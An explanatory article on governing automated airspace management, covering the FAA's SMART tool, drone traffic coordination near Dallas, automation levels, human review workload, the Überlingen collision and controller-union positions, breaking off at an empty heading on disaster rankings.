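# Governing AI-managed airspace: human authority, priority, privacy, auditing and failure

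## What automated airspace management does and why access has to be rationed

Airspace management means deciding which aircraft may fly where and when, and keeping them safely apart in flight. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does this for airliners. Its system handles roughly 16 million flights a year, with thousands of aircraft in the air at once, according to *Enhancing Aviation Data Sharing* (2026), an article from the Volpe Center, the transport department's research center.

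Computers have tracked and counted air traffic for decades, but software that proposes or decides who gets to use airspace is newer. Since September 2026 the FAA has run a planning tool, SMART, that forecasts congestion and suggests new routes and times for flights. In the suburbs of Dallas, delivery drones from two competing companies share the same low airspace, and the companies' computers compare and adjust the flight plans without a human controller. Both systems are allocators, meaning they decide or recommend which flights get which airspace, routes and times.

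### Why a large sky runs short

Most of the sky is empty most of the time, but space runs short at particular places and hours because flights converge on the same runways, routes between big cities and gaps between storms.

Runways are the plainest case. Suppose that aircraft on final approach fly at 140 knots and that controllers keep them 4 nautical miles apart. One lands every 103 seconds, which makes 35 an hour. If airlines have scheduled 42 arrivals evenly over that hour, the last of them lands 12 minutes late. Now let bad weather push the spacing to 5 miles. The runway takes 28 aircraft an hour, and the last arrival is 30 minutes late. One extra mile has more than doubled the delay, though no airline has added a flight. (These are round numbers for the sake of the arithmetic. Real spacing depends on the size of the aircraft, among other things, because a heavy jet leaves turbulence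 behind it that can upset a lighter one.)

Away from the airport, the limit is often how many aircraft a controller can follow at once. Each controller looks after a sector, a defined portion of airspace. If a sector can hold 15 aircraft and each takes 12 minutes to cross it, the sector can accept 75 an hour. If detours around a storm lengthen the crossing to 15 minutes, it can accept only 60. A short-staffed shift has a similar effect, so SMART takes controller staffing as an input. European planners expect the pressure to grow. sUAS News' *SESAR* (2026), an article on the European air traffic research programme of that name, gives a forecast of 50% more traffic by 2040 and quotes a manager at the electronics company Thales on the extra workload for controllers.

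Noise limits reduce capacity below what is physically possible. A night curfew closes a runway that could accept aircraft, and a cap on flights over the same houses limits a drone route that could carry more.

Landing pads limit drones much as runways limit aircraft. If a delivery drone occupies its pad for 90 seconds on departure and 90 seconds on return, one pad supports at most 20 deliveries an hour. The air between pads also fills up faster than the flights alone would fill it, because plans have to allow for wind and late launches. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour crosses a kilometre in 36 seconds. If its operator reserves that kilometre for three minutes, the reservation lasts five times as long as the crossing. Better prediction would free some of that time. Smaller safety margins would too, but they would increase the risk of collision.

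When requests exceed the limit, some flights have to wait, go around or stay on the ground. Much of today's rationing of airline traffic happens through delay. In the FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026), the June press release that announced the SMART contract, administrator Bryan Bedford says that staff "knowingly manage thousands of scheduling conflicts" every day and that these end up as delays for passengers. The agency also says that its present system has little ability to anticipate the effects of weather and runway closures and leaves large amounts of available airspace unused. Better forecasting can therefore relieve part of the shortage, but if 42 aircraft request a runway that can take 35, somebody or something still has to choose which seven to move. That choice gives one flight a slot (permission to use a runway, route or block of airspace at a stated time) and withholds it from another,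 so ranking rules matter a great deal when an air ambulance is among the applicants.

### Planning, separation and collision avoidance

Aviation manages congestion and collision risk over three time horizons. *Strategic planning* arranges routes and times before flight, from months to minutes ahead, so that demand stays within capacity and flight plans do not conflict. *Tactical separation* keeps airborne aircraft a safe distance apart, looking minutes ahead. *Collision avoidance* is the last protection, seconds before a possible collision.

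Three hours before an evening flight from Atlanta to Washington, planners might see that thunderstorms will cut the number of arrivals Washington can accept. They then delay the flight or route it further west, which is called strategic planning. Once the flight is airborne, a controller might notice that its path will cross another aircraft's at the same altitude in a few minutes and tell one of the pilots to turn, which is called tactical separation. If the controller misses the problem, or a pilot mishears the instruction, onboard equipment detects the other aircraft and issues an instruction to climb or descend at once.

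Low-altitude drones mostly fly outside this arrangement of controllers and crews. The FAA and industry have developed uncrewed aircraft system traffic management (UTM), a set of mostly automated services, to coordinate drone flights. The European Union's version is U-space. The degree of automation at each horizon differs considerably between the two kinds of traffic.

| Horizon | Airliners | Delivery drones using UTM |
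|---|---|---|
| Strategic planning: months to minutes before flight | Software forecasts and suggests; people decide | Software compares plans and changes them |
| Tactical separation: minutes ahead | Controllers give instructions, with software warnings to help them | No controller; software checks that each drone keeps to its plan |
| Collision avoidance: seconds ahead | On-board equipment issues a command; pilots normally fly it | Varies with the drone and its operator |

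The word "tactical" causes some confusion. *Flow Management Data and Services (FMDS)*, the FAA's page about its traffic planning software, uses the phrase "strategic and tactical traffic flow management". Flow management, even in its tactical form, adjusts how many aircraft arrive at a place in a given period. Controllers remain responsible for the separate task of keeping particular aircraft apart.

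Airliners have had systems that automatically compute manoeuvres to avoid collisions for decades, but coverage is still incomplete. At a Senate hearing in June 2026, witnesses urged wider use of ADS-B In, which lets an aircraft receive the positions other aircraft broadcast. According to FedScoop's *FAA brings on AI, software partner for ATC modernization* (2026), one witness said ADS-B In could have prevented the 2025 midair collision near Reagan National Airport in Washington, and US accident investigators had reached the same view in February. Retrofitting it costs about $50,000 per aircraft.

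The last layer is less settled between drones and crewed aircraft. A report by the Government Accountability Office, the audit office of the US Congress, found gaps in the FAA's planning for communication and collision avoidance between the two, according to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026).

An error in strategic planning usually causes delays before it threatens safety, because two later protections remain, but those protections have limits. If a plan sends 80 aircraft an hour through the 75-an-hour sector described above, the sector's controller has to deal with a problem that began hours earlier in someone else's planning.

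### How SMART is built and how its advice travels

In June 2026 the FAA hired Air Space Intelligence, a company that already sold route-planning software to airlines, to build two linked systems. Flow Management Data and Services (FMDS) will replace the aging software behind the agency's national command center. Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART), an enhancement within FMDS, will use its data to coordinate schedules and routes before aircraft depart. The 12-year contract is worth nearly $876 million, FedScoop reported. That sum covers both systems, although news stories often attribute all of it to SMART. The company expects to deploy both fully within 24 months.

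The company's airline product, Flyways, which Alaska Airlines has used since 2021, gives some idea of what the FAA bought. Rose (2026), in *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace*, describes how it uses traffic, wind and weather data to predict the conditions a flight will meet, then suggests routes for the airline's dispatchers to choose from. Alaska's managers told Rose that dispatchers doubted the tool at first but accepted it when they saw results. The FAA has a harder problem than one airline choosing routes for its own roughly 1,500 daily flights. An airline dispatcher can treat everyone else's traffic as given, but when a national planner moves one carrier's flight, conditions change for the others.

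SMART uses about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and controller staffing, according to Pope (2026), in *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool*. The FAA's fact sheet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, also lists airline schedules and airport capacity. The software uses these data to predict traffic flows and identify places where demand could exceed capacity. The "conflicts" the FAA mentions here are cases of too many flights for one place and hour, rather than two aircraft about to meet. SMART then looks for flights that planners could reroute or retime before the congestion builds, and it repeats the forecast through the day as conditions change.

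The FAA speaks of planning days, weeks and even months ahead, but useful forecasts of individual storms do not reach that far. At the longer ranges, the software must be working mainly from published schedules, planned runway closures and seasonal averages, so its advice a month out presumably differs in quality from its advice on the morning of the flight.

Agency specialists at the SMART center in Washington then check what the software proposes and send their scheduling recommendations to the national command center in Warrenton, Virginia, which forwards them to the facilities responsible for the affected airspace. Local managers there decide whether to act. In the case of the Atlanta flight, a manager at a center along the western route could reject that route because the sector is already busy or short of staff, even if the Washington specialists had endorsed it and the command center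 had forwarded it.

In Pope's account, specialists validate the advice and managers make the final choice. An Ars Technica report, quoted in Slashdot's *FAA Expands AI Advice to Manage Air Traffic Congestion* (2026), also has the specialists validating the advice but gives the final choice to local air traffic controllers. The difference matters for establishing who answers for a bad reroute, because a manager planning the next two hours has much more time to think than a controller separating aircraft at that moment. The FAA states clearly that controllers remain responsible for separation. Their union says the agency did not consult it on SMART's design, testing or introduction, according to BigGo Finance's *FAA Takes $875 Million AI Route Tool to All 22 Centers* (2026).

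SMART began limited operations on 21 September 2026 with flights at Reagan National, Dulles and Baltimore/Washington, the three main airports of the Washington area. The FAA then added the air traffic centers at Atlanta, Jacksonville and Miami. On 10 November it announced that it was extending the tool to the airspace of all 22 en route centers, which handle aircraft between airports. More than two dozen members of Congress had already asked for a pause, partly because of how the agency had tested the system.

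By the November announcement, SMART had helped reroute 180 flights in the Washington area, and the FAA has published the average savings in time and fuel. Those 180 flights amount to between three and four a day over 50 days, in a country with about 44,000 flights daily. The tool now covers the whole country, but the FAA has still credited it with moving very few flights, and the experience behind the expansion came mostly from a single region during one autumn.

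### How UTM plans a drone flight

UTM has no national command center. A drone operator either uses a traffic service provider, which is a company that runs UTM services, or builds the same functions for itself. Providers coordinate directly with one another, so they need a common procedure for exchanging plans and detecting conflicts. In the United States, that procedure comes from ASTM F3548-21, a technical standard published by ASTM International.

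The procedure starts when an operator files a *flight intent*, which describes the planned flight as blocks of space and time. Each block has an outline on the ground, a lower and upper altitude, and a start and end time. A delivery might need a dozen blocks to cover the trip from the depot to the customer and back.

The operator's provider next checks a shared index to learn which other providers hold intents in the same area. It then gets the relevant details from those providers and compares them with the operator's plan. Two blocks conflict only if they overlap on the ground, in height and in time. Suppose one company already holds a block from 50 to 90 metres above a street between 14:02 and 14:05, and a second company wants 60 to 100 metres above the same street between 14:04 and 14:07. The blocks conflict because they share the layer from 60 to 90 metres for one minute.

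The second company's software can delay the drone by a minute, lift the block above 90 metres or route it along another street, and then repeat the comparison. When nothing overlaps, the provider records the intent as accepted, and later applicants have to plan around it. Among flights of equal rank, this amounts to first come, first served.

After take-off, software compares the drone's position with its accepted blocks. If the drone strays outside them, the provider warns others with flights nearby. This monitoring matters because the method depends on drones being where their plans put them. It also depends on everyone taking part, because a hobbyist's drone or a low-flying helicopter with no flight intent on file does not appear in the comparison.

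Wing, the drone delivery company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, and its competitor Flytrex now use the method daily near Dallas. Wing (2025) describes a first demonstration in shared airspace in June 2024 and another that November, which the police department of Arlington, Texas, joined. During 2024 the FAA also issued drone delivery companies and UTM providers its first Letters of Acceptance for the approach. Daily operations in overlapping airspace began in May 2025, and by January 2026 the FAA's evaluation of UTM included 17 providers and operators.

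According to *Flytrex and Wing Report Zero Airspace Conflicts for Multi-Operator Drone Delivery* (McNabb, 2026), the two companies made about 8,000 deliveries in overlapping airspace at Little Elm and Wylie in January and February 2026 and reported no airspace conflicts. They flew at the same time on 30 of 31 active days, with more than ten hours of overlap a day. At Wylie, a Wing facility is 1.36 miles from the center of Flytrex's operations. Daily flights more than tripled from January to February.

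All of this is the companies' own reporting. McNabb attributes the results to Flytrex, and Unmanned Airspace's *Results are in from the first US automated UTM service* (2026) attributes them to both companies. The record is still useful because it comes from competitors carrying paying customers' orders rather than from a staged trial. But "no conflicts" refers to flight plans, which limits what it shows about safety. The companies say that the system "deconflicted" every flight intent, meaning that no two accepted plans claimed the same air at the same time. Neither report gives the number of plans that would have overlapped without coordination, or the number of drones that left their blocks in flight.

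The traffic was also moderate. About 8,000 flights over 31 days at two sites works out to 130 a day at each, or one every four or five minutes across a ten-hour day. Even if "no conflicts" is taken in the strongest sense, 8,000 flights without a conflict can only rule out fairly frequent ones. By the usual statistical rule (divide three by the number of trials), and assuming the flights are independent, the result is compatible at 95% confidence with a true rate of up to one conflict in about 2,700 flights, and a national delivery network would make that many flights in a morning.

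Company descriptions of the project also blur the difference between planning flights and managing aircraft in the air. The joint press release of May 2025, *Flytrex, Wing Implement Commercial Strategic Flight Coordination in Overlapping Airspace* (Business Wire), refers to "automating the separation of commercial drone flights", and Flytrex has since called the system a proof of concept for an autonomous equivalent of air traffic control. The system provides strategic coordination, which arranges plans so that drones should seldom need separating. This is valuable, but a controller's central job is to deal with aircraft already in the air, including those that have departed from their plans.

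### Which of these systems learn from data

A fully automatic system can use either machine learning or fixed rules. Machine learning fits a model to past examples, so the model's behaviour depends on the data as well as on what its programmers wrote. Fixed rules are steps that people have specified in advance.

SMART probably contains machine learning, but the FAA has not said so explicitly. Its fact sheet says that SMART analyzes its inputs "using AI", without naming a method. Rose describes the agency's plan as a bet on "predictive analytics", a term that covers both learned models and older statistics. Forecasting traffic from 200 data streams is a natural use for a learned model. Another learned model could choose which flight to move, but so could a conventional optimisation program that searches permitted routes. The difference matters to anyone who later has to explain a choice to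 an airline.

UTM's central check uses fixed rules to determine whether blocks overlap, so the same blocks always give the same answer. After a conflict, an operator may use any technique to plan a new route, including machine learning, because the new plan must pass the same check. Wing and Flytrex say their software adjusts flight paths automatically, but do not mention machine learning. TCAS, the long-established collision avoidance system on airliners, also follows fixed logic.

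The amount of AI in a system is a poor guide to how much control people have given up. Near Dallas, software takes drone flight plans from request to acceptance without a human decision, using rules that a person could work through on paper given enough time. The FAA advertises SMART as AI, but people review its advice at each stage before an airliner changes course.

### Where the drone rules stand in December 2026

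The United States still has no final regulation for routine drone flights beyond the pilot's line of sight. The FAA published its proposed rule, Part 108, on 7 August 2025, and Congress required a final rule within 16 months of that date. The agency sent its final text to the White House's regulatory review office on 10 July 2026 without making it public, according to *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* (Harrison, 2026). *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the rule was still at that office when the deadline passed on 7 December. The FAA has also not published a final version of Part 146, a companion regulation for traffic service providers. Meanwhile, operators depend on waivers and on arrangements such as the FAA's UTM evaluation.

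The European Union has had a law on automated drone airspace for years, but little airspace operates under it. Regulation 2021/664, in the consolidated text on EUR-Lex (2026), defines U-space airspace as a zone where drones may fly only with the support of U-space services. Those services include authorising each flight before take-off, when providers check flight plans against one another. The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, certified its first service provider, Anra Technologies, in May 2025, as AIN's *EASA Certifies First U-space ATM Service Provider For Uncrewed Aircraft* (2025) reported. A year later, Butterworth-Hayes (2026), in *Airspace World 2026*, identified only one fully certified U-space airspace operating in the Union, at San Salvo in Italy. It opened on 1 January 2026 for experimental and emergency flights, after Amazon had dropped its plan to deliver parcels by drone there,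 according to Aviontourism's *ENAC launches the first European U-Space* (2025). Outside the Union, the Swiss regulator FOCA expects to have Zurich's U-space fully in place by the end of 2026 and will then make its services mandatory for drone pilots in the area. EASA has meanwhile proposed a lighter class of U-space airspace. FLARM, which makes collision-warning equipment and has criticised U-space since 2021, welcomes the plan in its post *EASA proposes U-space Light* because it would drop compulsory flight authorisation.

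## Which decisions people should keep

Planners approve SMART's suggestions one at a time, while the drone software near Dallas applies rules that engineers and officials wrote beforehand. The phrase "human in the loop" covers several kinds of authority, so it hides this difference.

### Four forms of human authority

Human authority over an allocator means a person's power to settle what the system does. People can exercise it in four ways:

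- *Writing the rule in advance.* Officials decide, say, that an air ambulance goes ahead of a parcel, and the software applies this to every later case.
- *Approving each decision.* The software proposes a change, and nothing happens until a person agrees.
- *Vetoing a decision.* The software goes ahead unless a person objects in time.
- *Stopping the system.* A person switches the allocator off, or prevents it from accepting new flights in one area.

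Approval and veto differ mainly when nobody answers. Suppose a planner leaves the desk for five minutes and the system suggests ten reroutes around a storm. If reroutes need approval, all ten wait, and some of those flights may lose their chance to avoid the storm. If the planner only has a veto, all ten take effect, including any bad ones. An agency choosing between the two is therefore choosing whether to risk missing good reroutes or making bad ones when its staff are busy.

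Authority differs from responsibility, which means having to answer for the result. A manager who approves 200 reroutes an hour may be blamed for a bad one without having had a real chance to catch it. Authority also differs from handling the controls. An airline pilot who climbs because a collision alert requires it is flying the aircraft but did not choose to climb.

### How researchers and regulators grade automation

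The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the agency's human factors standard, defines automation as a device or system independently doing something that a human used to do. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) distinguishes four kinds of work that a machine can take over: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do and carrying out the choice. Designers can automate each to a different degree, so automation need not be all or nothing. For choosing and acting, the paper uses a ten-level scale that goes back to work by Sheridan and William Verplank.

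| Level | What the computer does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Nothing happens |
| 2 to 4 | Offers all the options (2), a few (3) or one (4) | Nothing happens |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Nothing happens |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The computer acts |
| 7 to 9 | Acts, then informs the person always (7), on request (8) or when its own logic calls for it (9) | The computer has already acted |
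| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | The computer has already acted |

Approval is level 5 and veto is level 6. The scale has no level for writing the rules, because it grades how a computer and a person share a single decision after somebody has set up the system. A level 10 allocator could still apply a ranking that elected officials wrote in full.

Parasuraman and colleagues wanted designers to choose a level of automation mainly by how it affects people's workload, awareness of the situation, tendency to stop checking and loss of skills. The machine's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action were secondary. Under this approach, an agency can automate forecasting heavily and still leave the choice of flights to its staff.

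EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, based its own levels on the 2000 paper. Its March 2024 concept paper defines authority as the ability to decide without the other party's approval, and grades systems by how much of that ability the human user keeps. The right-hand column below gives examples from airspace management.

| EASA level | The person's authority | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| 1A, human augmentation | Full | Software forecasts an overcrowded sector |
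| 1B, human assistance | Full | Software suggests three routes, and a planner chooses and issues one |
| 2A, human-AI cooperation | Full | A planner chooses a route, and software puts it into effect |
| 2B, human-AI collaboration | Partial | Software retimes some flights itself, and a planner can step in on any of them |
| 3A, safeguarded advanced automation | Limited, after an alert | A supervisor of a drone fleet ends one flight when an alert sounds |
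| 3B, non-supervised advanced automation | None | Software allocates with no user involved |

The important boundary is between levels 2B and 3A. Up to 2B, the user must be able to intervene in every decision or action, but at 3A the user can override the system only where safety requires it. The 2024 guidance stops at level 2B. In June 2026, EASA (2026) published a draft that extends the guidance to level 3, where the user may be remote or absent, and took comments until 12 August. EASA now also lists a level 0, for software that gathers and analyses information without dealing directly with a user or contributing to a decision.

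Based on the FAA's description, SMART would probably be a level 1B system. The 2024 table doesn't cover the drone software near Dallas, even though that software acts without approval, because EASA classifies only systems that contain machine learning. The levels therefore cannot identify every decision that software has taken over. They also don't measure what is at stake. A tool that suggests which of two hospital flights should wait and a tool that suggests a radio frequency could both be 1B.

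### The argument for a person in each decision

The usual case for human control of allocation has three premises:

1. Some allocations are value judgements.
2. A value judgement needs an accountable person.
3. That person can judge well in the time available.

If all three hold, a person should make those allocations.

A value judgement is a choice that people can disagree about even when they agree on the facts, because they weigh the interests differently. When 42 flights are due to use a runway that can take 35, planners could delay the seven with the fewest passengers, spread the delay evenly among the airlines, or protect the last flight of the day to a small town. A forecast can't show which option is right. Checking whether two drones' blocks of airspace overlap takes only arithmetic and involves no value judgement.

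Value judgements can be hard to notice in software. A program that minimises total passenger delay treats a one-minute delay for each of 180 passengers as equal to a three-hour delay for one passenger. Somebody chose to treat them as equal, perhaps without noticing. Value judgements are therefore more common in allocation than they look, but engineers make many of them when they set the weights, months before any particular flight.

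Accountability means that a person can be made to give reasons, and that others can question those reasons and impose consequences. Software cannot be held accountable in this way, and few people dispute that. But the official who approved the weights can answer for them as well as a planner can answer for one reroute. The need for accountability therefore supports having people write the rules at least as strongly as it supports having them approve each case.

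The best reason for case-by-case approval as well is that rules miss things. An aircraft carrying a donated kidney might appear in the data as an ordinary cargo flight, and a planner reviewing the flight can spot the mistake. That works only if the planner has time to check and is still in the habit of doing so.

### Whether reviewers have the time

An allocator for a busy region might make 600 proposals an hour, which would give a single reviewer six seconds for each. If each takes 20 seconds to review, an hour's proposals require 3.3 person-hours of work. Four people could keep up if nothing interrupted them, each deciding a case every 24 seconds. If each person spends a quarter of the hour on breaks and handovers, the agency needs five.

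A person can see in twenty seconds that a new route avoids a storm, but probably can't find out in that time whether the delay will push a crew past its legal working hours or whether a patient on board can wait. Reviewing the same 600 proposals for two minutes each would take 20 person-hours every hour.

Reviewers also miss bad proposals and reject sound ones. Suppose 1% of the proposals are bad, or six an hour. A reviewer who catches five of them but wrongly rejects 2% of the sound ones will turn down about 12 sound proposals an hour. Most of the reviewer's objections will be wrong, and colleagues may start to discount them.

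SMART is far below this volume. Reviewing the 180 flights it helped reroute in its first seven weeks would have taken one person an hour in total, at 20 seconds each, though planners presumably also looked at suggestions they rejected. If SMART suggested changes for one in twenty of the country's 44,000 daily flights, planners would receive about 140 suggestions an hour over a 16-hour day. Reviewing them for two minutes each would occupy nearly five people. A national agency can staff that, so the number of suggestions is not a good argument against human approval for airliners.

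Having a person approve each flight plan is less practical for drones. The two shared sites near Dallas each handled roughly 13 flights an hour in early 2026, and 46 sites like them would generate about 600 plans an hour. Waiting for approval would also delay deliveries that customers expect within minutes.

### What happens to people who mostly watch

More staff would solve the shortage of time, but supervision has another problem, which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. Designers who consider operators unreliable automate every task they can and leave operators the rest. The operators then have to watch a system that rarely fails, which people do badly for long periods, and take over when it does fail, which requires skills they no longer practise. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need a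 person, might require the most spending on training.

A controller who resolves 40 conflicts a shift by hand gets plenty of practice. If software takes over 95% of them, the controller resolves only two, and those are likely to be the ones the software handles worst.

Recent experiments support part of this. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), 204 students did a simulated control task in which they had to spot pairs of aircraft that would come too close and move one of them. For half the students, software found and resolved these conflicts automatically. For the rest, it only highlighted aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the student decided whether they would conflict. In each group, the software missed six of the 30 conflicts, which the students had to catch unaided.

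Students with the more automated version took 12.1 seconds longer to fix the conflicts that the software had missed. In that time, two airliners approaching head-on at 480 knots each would close 3.2 nautical miles, and the required separation is five. The groups did not differ significantly in how many of the missed conflicts they caught.

The size of the effect may be different in real control rooms. The students had about an hour's training and practice, while controllers have years. On the other hand, the software failed about once every 15 minutes, which gave the students good reason to stay alert. In real use, months might pass between serious errors, and long quiet stretches could make the problem worse.

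Students in the experiment whose trust in the software rose above their own usual level went on to catch more of its misses, while those who felt more tired or more heavily loaded than usual caught fewer. This complicates the common idea that trust leads to over-reliance, which means accepting a machine's output without checking it where it is unreliable. An earlier experiment by the same group had linked rising trust to slower responses, but this one did not reproduce that result. Managing fatigue and workload looks like a safer recommendation than telling staff to be suspicious.

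Other research supports the main effect. Griffiths and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Onnasch and others, in which more automation reduced workload and improved routine performance but weakened awareness of the situation and recovery from failures. *Vigilance decrements in air traffic control as an aviation safety risk*, a review from August 2026, lists slower response when automation handles routine work as one of the ways controllers' attention fails. Jamieson and Skraaning, however, agree with Kaber that models of automation levels may not describe how operators behave in real complex systems, and they want studies to move out of artificial settings. Their criticism of artificial settings is fair for an experiment with students and a median of eight aircraft on the screen.

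People can therefore judge well in the time available for some of the decisions assigned to them, but not for others. A planner with an hour, a handful of cases and regular practice can do so, but a reviewer with six seconds can't, even if the role requires it. In a September paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) similarly says that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It suggests that regulators ask whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal operations as well as normal ones.

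### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

The most serious test of human authority against an automatic instruction ended in a mid-air collision near Überlingen, in southern Germany, late one evening. A Tupolev Tu-154 was carrying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona, and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots was flying from Bergamo to Brussels. Both were at 36,000 feet on crossing paths, under the control of the Zurich centre. All 71 people died. The account below follows *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official report of Germany's accident investigation bureau (BFU).

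One controller was handling all of Zurich's traffic because his colleague had gone to rest, a night-time habit that management had tolerated for years. He was working two screens and two radio frequencies, and a delayed Airbus approaching Friedrichshafen was taking up most of his attention. Technicians had put the radar system into a reduced mode for maintenance, which removed the visual warning of approaching conflicts, and he did not know it was gone. The direct telephone lines to neighbouring centres were also off. Just over two minutes before the collision, a controller in Karlsruhe received a conflict warning and tried to phone Zurich but could not get through.

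Both aircraft carried TCAS, the on-board collision avoidance system. Fifty seconds before the collision, it alerted both crews to nearby traffic. Seven seconds later, the Zurich controller noticed the conflict and told the Tupolev to descend quickly. As he finished speaking, TCAS instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend.

The Boeing's captain followed the alert. In the Tupolev, a copilot with no official duties on the flight pointed out that TCAS was telling them to climb. The captain answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then repeated his instruction and told them that the other aircraft was to their right, when it was to their left. TCAS told the Boeing to descend faster. Its crew reported by radio that they were descending on a TCAS instruction, but the controller did not take in the message, partly because others were transmitting at the same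 time. By then he believed he had solved the problem and had gone back to handling the Airbus. Eight seconds before the collision, TCAS told the Tupolev to climb faster. Both aircraft were descending when they collided at 34,890 feet.

The Tupolev crew's choice was understandable. The wording of their operations manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in collision avoidance, and the BFU found the international rules incomplete and partly contradictory. *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* (Albright, 2012) reports that US rules already required pilots to follow TCAS when it conflicted with a controller's instruction. It also describes a near-collision between two Japan Airlines aircraft in January 2001, after a controller's instruction had contradicted TCAS. The pilots saw each other in time.

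Three months after Überlingen, the BFU urged the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, to require pilots to follow a TCAS instruction regardless of what a controller says before, during or after it, unless complying would be too dangerous. In 2004, the BFU added that pilots should never manoeuvre in the opposite direction to the one TCAS gives. ICAO's procedures now require pilots to follow the instruction even when it contradicts a controller's. Once a crew reports that it is doing so, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's flight path until the crew reports that the conflict is over.

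The rule is based on how the TCAS units on the two aircraft coordinate. When one tells its crew to climb, the other tells its crew to descend, so a crew that does the opposite moves into the other aircraft's escape path. The controller cannot correct this because he does not automatically see the TCAS instructions. The investigators, quoted by FlightGlobal, wrote that following such an instruction is the only procedure the system's design allows.

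This accident makes it hard to argue that a human should always have the last word. The Tupolev's captain gave the controller the last word, as his manual told him to, but the controller had worse information than the machine. The principle also doesn't specify which human should decide when a controller, two captains and a copilot are all involved. The present rule still preserves human authority, because people wrote it in advance after studying what happens when crews have to choose, and the pilot may disobey the machine only if obeying would endanger the aircraft.

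Überlingen is a weaker guide to who should allocate airspace. TCAS has one undisputed goal and works from measured positions using fixed logic. An allocator that chooses between a hospital flight and a hundred parcel deliveries has no agreed goal. People could also have prevented the collision well before TCAS was needed if the Zurich control centre had kept two controllers on duty, left the phones working and told the controller which warnings he had lost.

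### What the FAA, the controllers and SESAR want

The FAA presents SMART as a planning aid. According to BigGo Finance, the agency has said that the software cannot "replace the critical role air traffic controllers play" or take control of an aircraft. The FAA's position is therefore that people approve the plans and control the separation between aircraft.

The National Air Traffic Controllers Association (NATCA), the US controllers' union, wants humans to keep the job of separating aircraft. "Humans will separate airplanes," its president, Nick Daniels, said in April 2026. "Humans will be responsible for human lives." But AVweb's *FAA SMART Airspace Tool Could Demo In September* reports that he also said a system to help manage the airspace before the day begins had been missing. This is close to the FAA's own position, and it means NATCA supports planning software in principle.

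The quarrel that followed was about how the FAA introduced SMART. *FAA's Rollout of SMART AI System Left Out ATC Union* (Daleo, 2026) reports that the agency left NATCA out of the tool's development but involved major airlines. In a letter of 9 October, members of Congress wrote that, according to several sources, frontline safety workers had learned of the rollout days ahead or not at all, with no time to learn how the tool worked (Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, 2026). If that is right, it weakens the FAA's case for its safeguard. A local manager can formally reject a reroute, but needs some idea of when the software goes wrong to use that power well. Under EASA's 2024 guidance, applicants should involve user representatives in planning, design and testing, and document this. The guidance does not bind the FAA, but it is a sensible standard to hold the agency to.

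The International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations (IFATCA) takes a broader position than Daniels's remark about separation. Its long-standing policy is that automation should support controllers, that controllers must keep overall control of the system, and that employers and regulators must make clear what controllers are legally responsible for when they work with automation. The last point covers the manager who signs off 200 reroutes an hour. The demand for overall control is harder to apply as written, because TCAS already overrides the controller for the seconds it is active.

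Advocates of higher automation in Europe's SESAR programme expect automation to go well beyond NATCA's limit. The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Automation roadmap* describes four successive roles for people, numbered separately from EASA's levels. A *decision-maker* chooses among options that software presents. A *director* examines the software's best solution, improves it if necessary and has the final say. A *supervisor* decides which aircraft the software will guide and can override it. A *safeguarder* oversees a system that runs by itself and suggests handing work back when it nears its design limits. Under the roadmap, European air traffic management would reach the director stage by 2035 and, for some phases of flight, the safeguarder stage by 2045.

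Its supporters argue that traffic is becoming more complex, and that automation should develop until it handles situations at least as well as a person would. They also want to involve the workforce early in design and to train controllers so that they keep their skills. Their best reply to NATCA is that a controller overloaded with aircraft may protect lives less well than software would. But the safeguarder stage raises Bainbridge's problem, because the system would hand traffic back when it is hardest to manage, to people who have spent the shift watching the automation run. A 12-second delay matters much more in that handover than in planning. SESAR has nearly two decades to show that training can prevent this problem, but the available experiments do not show it yet.

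### Closing airspace

During a fire at a chemical warehouse, the fire service might want drones kept two kilometres away so that its helicopter can work. If a duty officer has to approve the closure and takes four minutes to answer, a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers nearly seven kilometres in that time. It could start well outside the zone and reach the fire before the officer replies.

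A veto works better here. Officials decide in advance which services may request an emergency closure and how large it may be. The software applies a valid request at once, and the officer has perhaps ten minutes to cancel or confirm it. At a site as busy as those near Dallas, a mistaken ten-minute closure would delay about two deliveries. Reopening the airspace should wait for a person's approval, because a mistake there could put drones in the helicopter's path.

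An airspace closure lasting a day needs a person's decision before it begins. The authorities might want to keep airborne cameras away from a demonstration, or give a neighbourhood a quiet Sunday. Both uses of public power are open to dispute, and there is time to consider them, so someone should have to sign the order and defend it.

### Refusing an emergency request

Suppose an operator asks to fly a defibrillator to a patient through air that other drones have reserved. Software can safely grant this by itself if it can move the other flights, because a mistaken grant would only make a few parcels late. A mistaken refusal may lead to a death, so a person should review refusals. They are also rare enough to review. If two of 600 requests an hour were emergencies that the software could not fit in, a person could spend five minutes on each and use only ten minutes of the hour.

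A person should decide who gives way, but should not be able to approve a path that leads into another aircraft. If the direct route is physically blocked, the software should immediately offer the fastest safe one while the person considers whether to clear a better one. Someone also has to decide beforehand what the software does if nobody answers. For a single emergency, the sensible default is to move the commercial flights. If two emergencies need the same airspace, stopping the allocator would help neither patient, so the software needs a written tie-break to apply until a person steps in.

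### Changing the ranking during a disaster

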